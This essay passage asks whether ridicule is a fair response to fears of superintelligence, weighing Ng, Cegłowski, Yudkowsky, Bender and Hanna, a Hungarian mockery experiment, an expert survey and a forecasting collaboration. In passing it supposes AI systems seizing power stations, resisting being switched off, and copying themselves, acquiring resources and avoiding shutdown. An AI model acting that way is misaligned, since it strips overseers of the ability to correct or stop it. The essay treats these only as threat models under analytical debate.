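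**Overpopulation on Mars.** Andrew Ng's comparison of fearing superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars works only against some opponents. Hardly anyone thinks engineers should work on Martian overcrowding today, but someone who thinks every conceivable future problem deserves attention now would have to accept that they should, so the comparison refutes her. People who fear superintelligence argue more narrowly that it could arrive quickly and leave no chance to correct a mistake. A Martian city would fill up over many years, and its residents could respond after they noticed the crowding, so this argument doesn't commit anyone to working on the Mars problem now. Ng also claims that nobody could yet do useful work on the dangers of superintelligence, which doesn't depend on the comparison.

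Of the three stories, the one about the joke-telling robot keeps the most of Bostrom's argument. But the fatal joke doesn't follow from his premises, so the story fails the second question. Cegłowski could have had the robot seize the world's power stations to compute better jokes, which would fit the premises. But Bostrom already accepts that outcome as plausible, so deriving it wouldn't refute him unless the critic also showed that it is false, and the story shows only that it is strange.

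### How much should strangeness count?

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky called the habit of treating strange claims as false the "absurdity heuristic" and warned that it misleads people when they have better evidence than their first impression. In another post that year, *Stranger Than History*, he listed facts about physics and the future that would have sounded like nonsense to a person in 1901, including that nothing can exceed a certain speed and that billions of adding machines would form a worldwide network.

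The warning is sound, but it doesn't make strange predictions credible. Yudkowsky chose his examples in 2007, when he knew which predictions had come true. Someone in 1901 would have heard them among many equally odd predictions that turned out to be wrong. Strangeness is therefore a fair reason to start with a low probability, as the householder did with her UFO visitors. It should matter less as people gather evidence about the claim itself.

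In *The AI Con* (2025), a book against AI hype, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna recommend "ridicule as praxis", meaning mockery as a deliberate form of resistance. On their podcast, they read out inflated claims about AI and make fun of them. In their view, people who promise that AI will save the world and people who fear it will end the world both exaggerate what the technology can do.

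An AI company's announcement gets some of its authority from its solemn tone, and an audience that has laughed at it may find it easier to ask whether the product works. Shaftesbury would have recognised this use of ridicule. Suppose a company says its chatbot can replace a doctor, and a comedian reads aloud the chatbot's advice on treating a bone that humans don't have. The joke is a good refutation because the company's claim is about an existing product, and the error shows that the claim is false.

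Nobody can test a prediction about superintelligence this way, because there is no product to try. Mocking a pompous forecaster may rightly make the audience less deferential, but it doesn't change how likely the prediction is to be true. Jokes about current products can also go out of date. Mockery of GPT-3's arithmetic was accurate when Gary Marcus caught it failing to count trophies, but GPT-4 could do the same sum.

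### An asteroid and a resurrection

Astronomers who warned about asteroid impacts used to complain of a "giggle factor", the tendency of officials and reporters to laugh before they had looked at the evidence. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of telescopes to search for dangerous objects. Two years later, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. In 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

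Giggling about asteroid impacts was never evidence about their probability, which astronomers could estimate from craters and the orbits of known asteroids.

The French Prophets, on the other hand, deserved ridicule. They announced that Thomas Emes, a member who had died in December 1707, would rise from his grave in London on 25 May 1708, and one of their leaders, John Lacy, published a pamphlet inviting people to watch. About 20,000 came. When Emes failed to appear, Lacy explained that the miracle could not go ahead because the crowd might have attacked the risen man. The sect then lost much of its influence. Shaftesbury's puppets can't have been the only cause, since such a public failure would have hurt the prophets even if nobody had laughed.

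A sceptical Londoner could have dismissed the resurrection before the predicted day, because the prophets offered only their own inspiration as evidence. The fear of superintelligence has more support, including a causal mechanism and some laboratory results, but no evidence as solid as an impact crater. The asteroid story is also a poor reason to expect that warnings about AI will be vindicated, because people retell the warnings that came true and forget most of the foolish ones.

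### Does mockery change minds?

A bad argument can still persuade. The most relevant experiment is about conspiracy theories rather than AI. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, recruited 813 Hungarians from an online panel and analysed the 709 who listened to the recordings to the end. Participants first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that Jews, bankers and the European Union secretly controlled Hungary's fate. They rated their agreement with eight statements about this, listened to a second recording, and rated the statements again.

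Each person then heard a second recording, chosen at random from four. The first corrected the theory's errors with facts and figures. The second ridiculed people who believe such things, comparing them to those who think lizard men run the world. The third was an appeal for empathy with the groups the theory blamed, and the fourth, the control, was a weather forecast.

The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small.

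| Second recording | Fall in belief after listening | Belief compared with the weather group afterwards | p-value of that comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and figures | 0.13 | 0.27 lower | 0.011 |
| Ridicule | 0.11 | 0.20 lower | 0.059 |
| Empathy | 0.05 | 0.10 lower | 0.333 |

Ridicule and rational argument both reduced belief only slightly, by roughly three points on a scale from 8 to 88. The difference from the weather group looks larger, but the groups' starting scores differed a little by chance, so the first column is a better guide to the recordings' effect. Only the rational recording did significantly better than the weather forecast (p < 0.05).

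Even this modest success is hard to attribute to mockery, because the ridiculing speech also addressed the theory's logical flaws. Some listeners may have changed their answers because of the reasoning, and others because they didn't want to resemble people who believe in lizard men. Listeners gave their ratings immediately after the recordings, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted.

Orosz and colleagues expected ridicule to work by making people want to keep their distance from a laughable group. That pressure would be just as strong if the group were right. An engineer who doesn't want his colleagues to think he belongs to a doomsday cult has a motive to reject the fear of AI, or at least keep quiet about it, whatever he thinks of Bostrom's premises.

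Committed believers may also react differently from a sample of the general public. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’* (2025), a study of former conspiracy theorists, concludes that mockery is ineffective for debunking and may make believers defensive, and suggests that rational arguments without personal attacks seem less threatening. However, former believers may not know exactly what changed their minds.

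### Vaccinating an audience

Cegłowski told the story of the joke-telling robot to "vaccinate" his listeners, and he hoped they would leave "more immune to the seductions of AI". The psychologist William McGuire used the same metaphor in the 1960s, when he proposed that people who meet a weakened form of an argument, together with replies to it, can more easily resist the full argument later. Cegłowski's talk has both parts, a caricature of Bostrom followed by a list of objections.

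Some evidence supports related methods. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a systematic review, reports three comparisons in which people who had been taught to resist persuasion tactics believed conspiracy theories less than control groups did, with a *d* between 0.3 and 0.56. These effects are larger than that of the Hungarian recordings, but the experiments differed too much for a direct comparison. The review found that encouraging analytical thinking also helped, but the effects were small.

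None of these experiments used a caricature of AI risk, so they can't show that Cegłowski's vaccine worked. Any protection could fade quickly, because a listener who remembers the argument as a story about a fatal joke might later read Bostrom, find no such joke, and wonder what the talk had left out. A fair summary followed by good objections would not have this weakness.

More seriously, resistance to an argument is useful only if the argument is bad. Tobacco companies would have benefited from making smokers resistant to the evidence on lung cancer. Listeners would have had to examine Bostrom's reasons to tell whether Cegłowski was protecting them from a delusion or making them resist a valid warning.

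### How well do AI experts know the argument?

Many AI experts know little about the literature on these reasons. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or had published research on it. Of the 111 who answered, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and a tenth were AI safety researchers.

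Field asked respondents how familiar they were with several terms. For "instrumental convergence", the name of Bostrom's claim about resources and survival, 63% said they had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The survey's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the detailed results.) A third said the same about "the AI alignment problem", a much more basic term. The respondents who worried least about catastrophe tended to be the least familiar with terms like these.

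This partly supports Yampolskiy's suspicion that many sceptics haven't read the literature. But the pattern has other explanations. Someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about it. Devout people likewise usually know more theology than atheists do, but that doesn't show that God exists. A respondent could also understand that a machine can't finish its work once it's switched off, but not know the technical name for the idea. And 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

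The sample is also small. The response rate was 10%, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Most experts in the survey don't appear to find the subject laughable. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who doubted parts of the case. However, 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, 42% thought AI that outperforms humans was too far away to worry about, and 35% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved system. Field sorted the beliefs into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

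### Two months of serious argument

If ignorance and mockery were the main obstacles to agreement, a long and respectful discussion should bring the two sides together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt at such a discussion, held in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. They spent many hours reading and debating, and worked together to find questions whose answers would change their minds.

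The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent testers would discover, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

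Pinker and Alexander were still far apart at the end of their exchange of letters. The forecasters' project makes it less convincing to blame the insults, because its participants made a serious effort to understand one another and still disagreed. That doesn't show that courtesy is useless, because the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly and had no comparison group that traded jokes instead.

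The project did find some agreement between the sceptics and the worried group, and dismissing the risk as superstition hides it. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the forecasts for the next thousand years, over which even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% for a broad set of severe outcomes, including extinction, a major fall in population and widespread misery, while the worried group's was 40%. Many of these sceptics evidently expected events to move slowly and didn't regard the danger as absurd, so a joke about killer robots would misrepresent their view as well as their opponents'.
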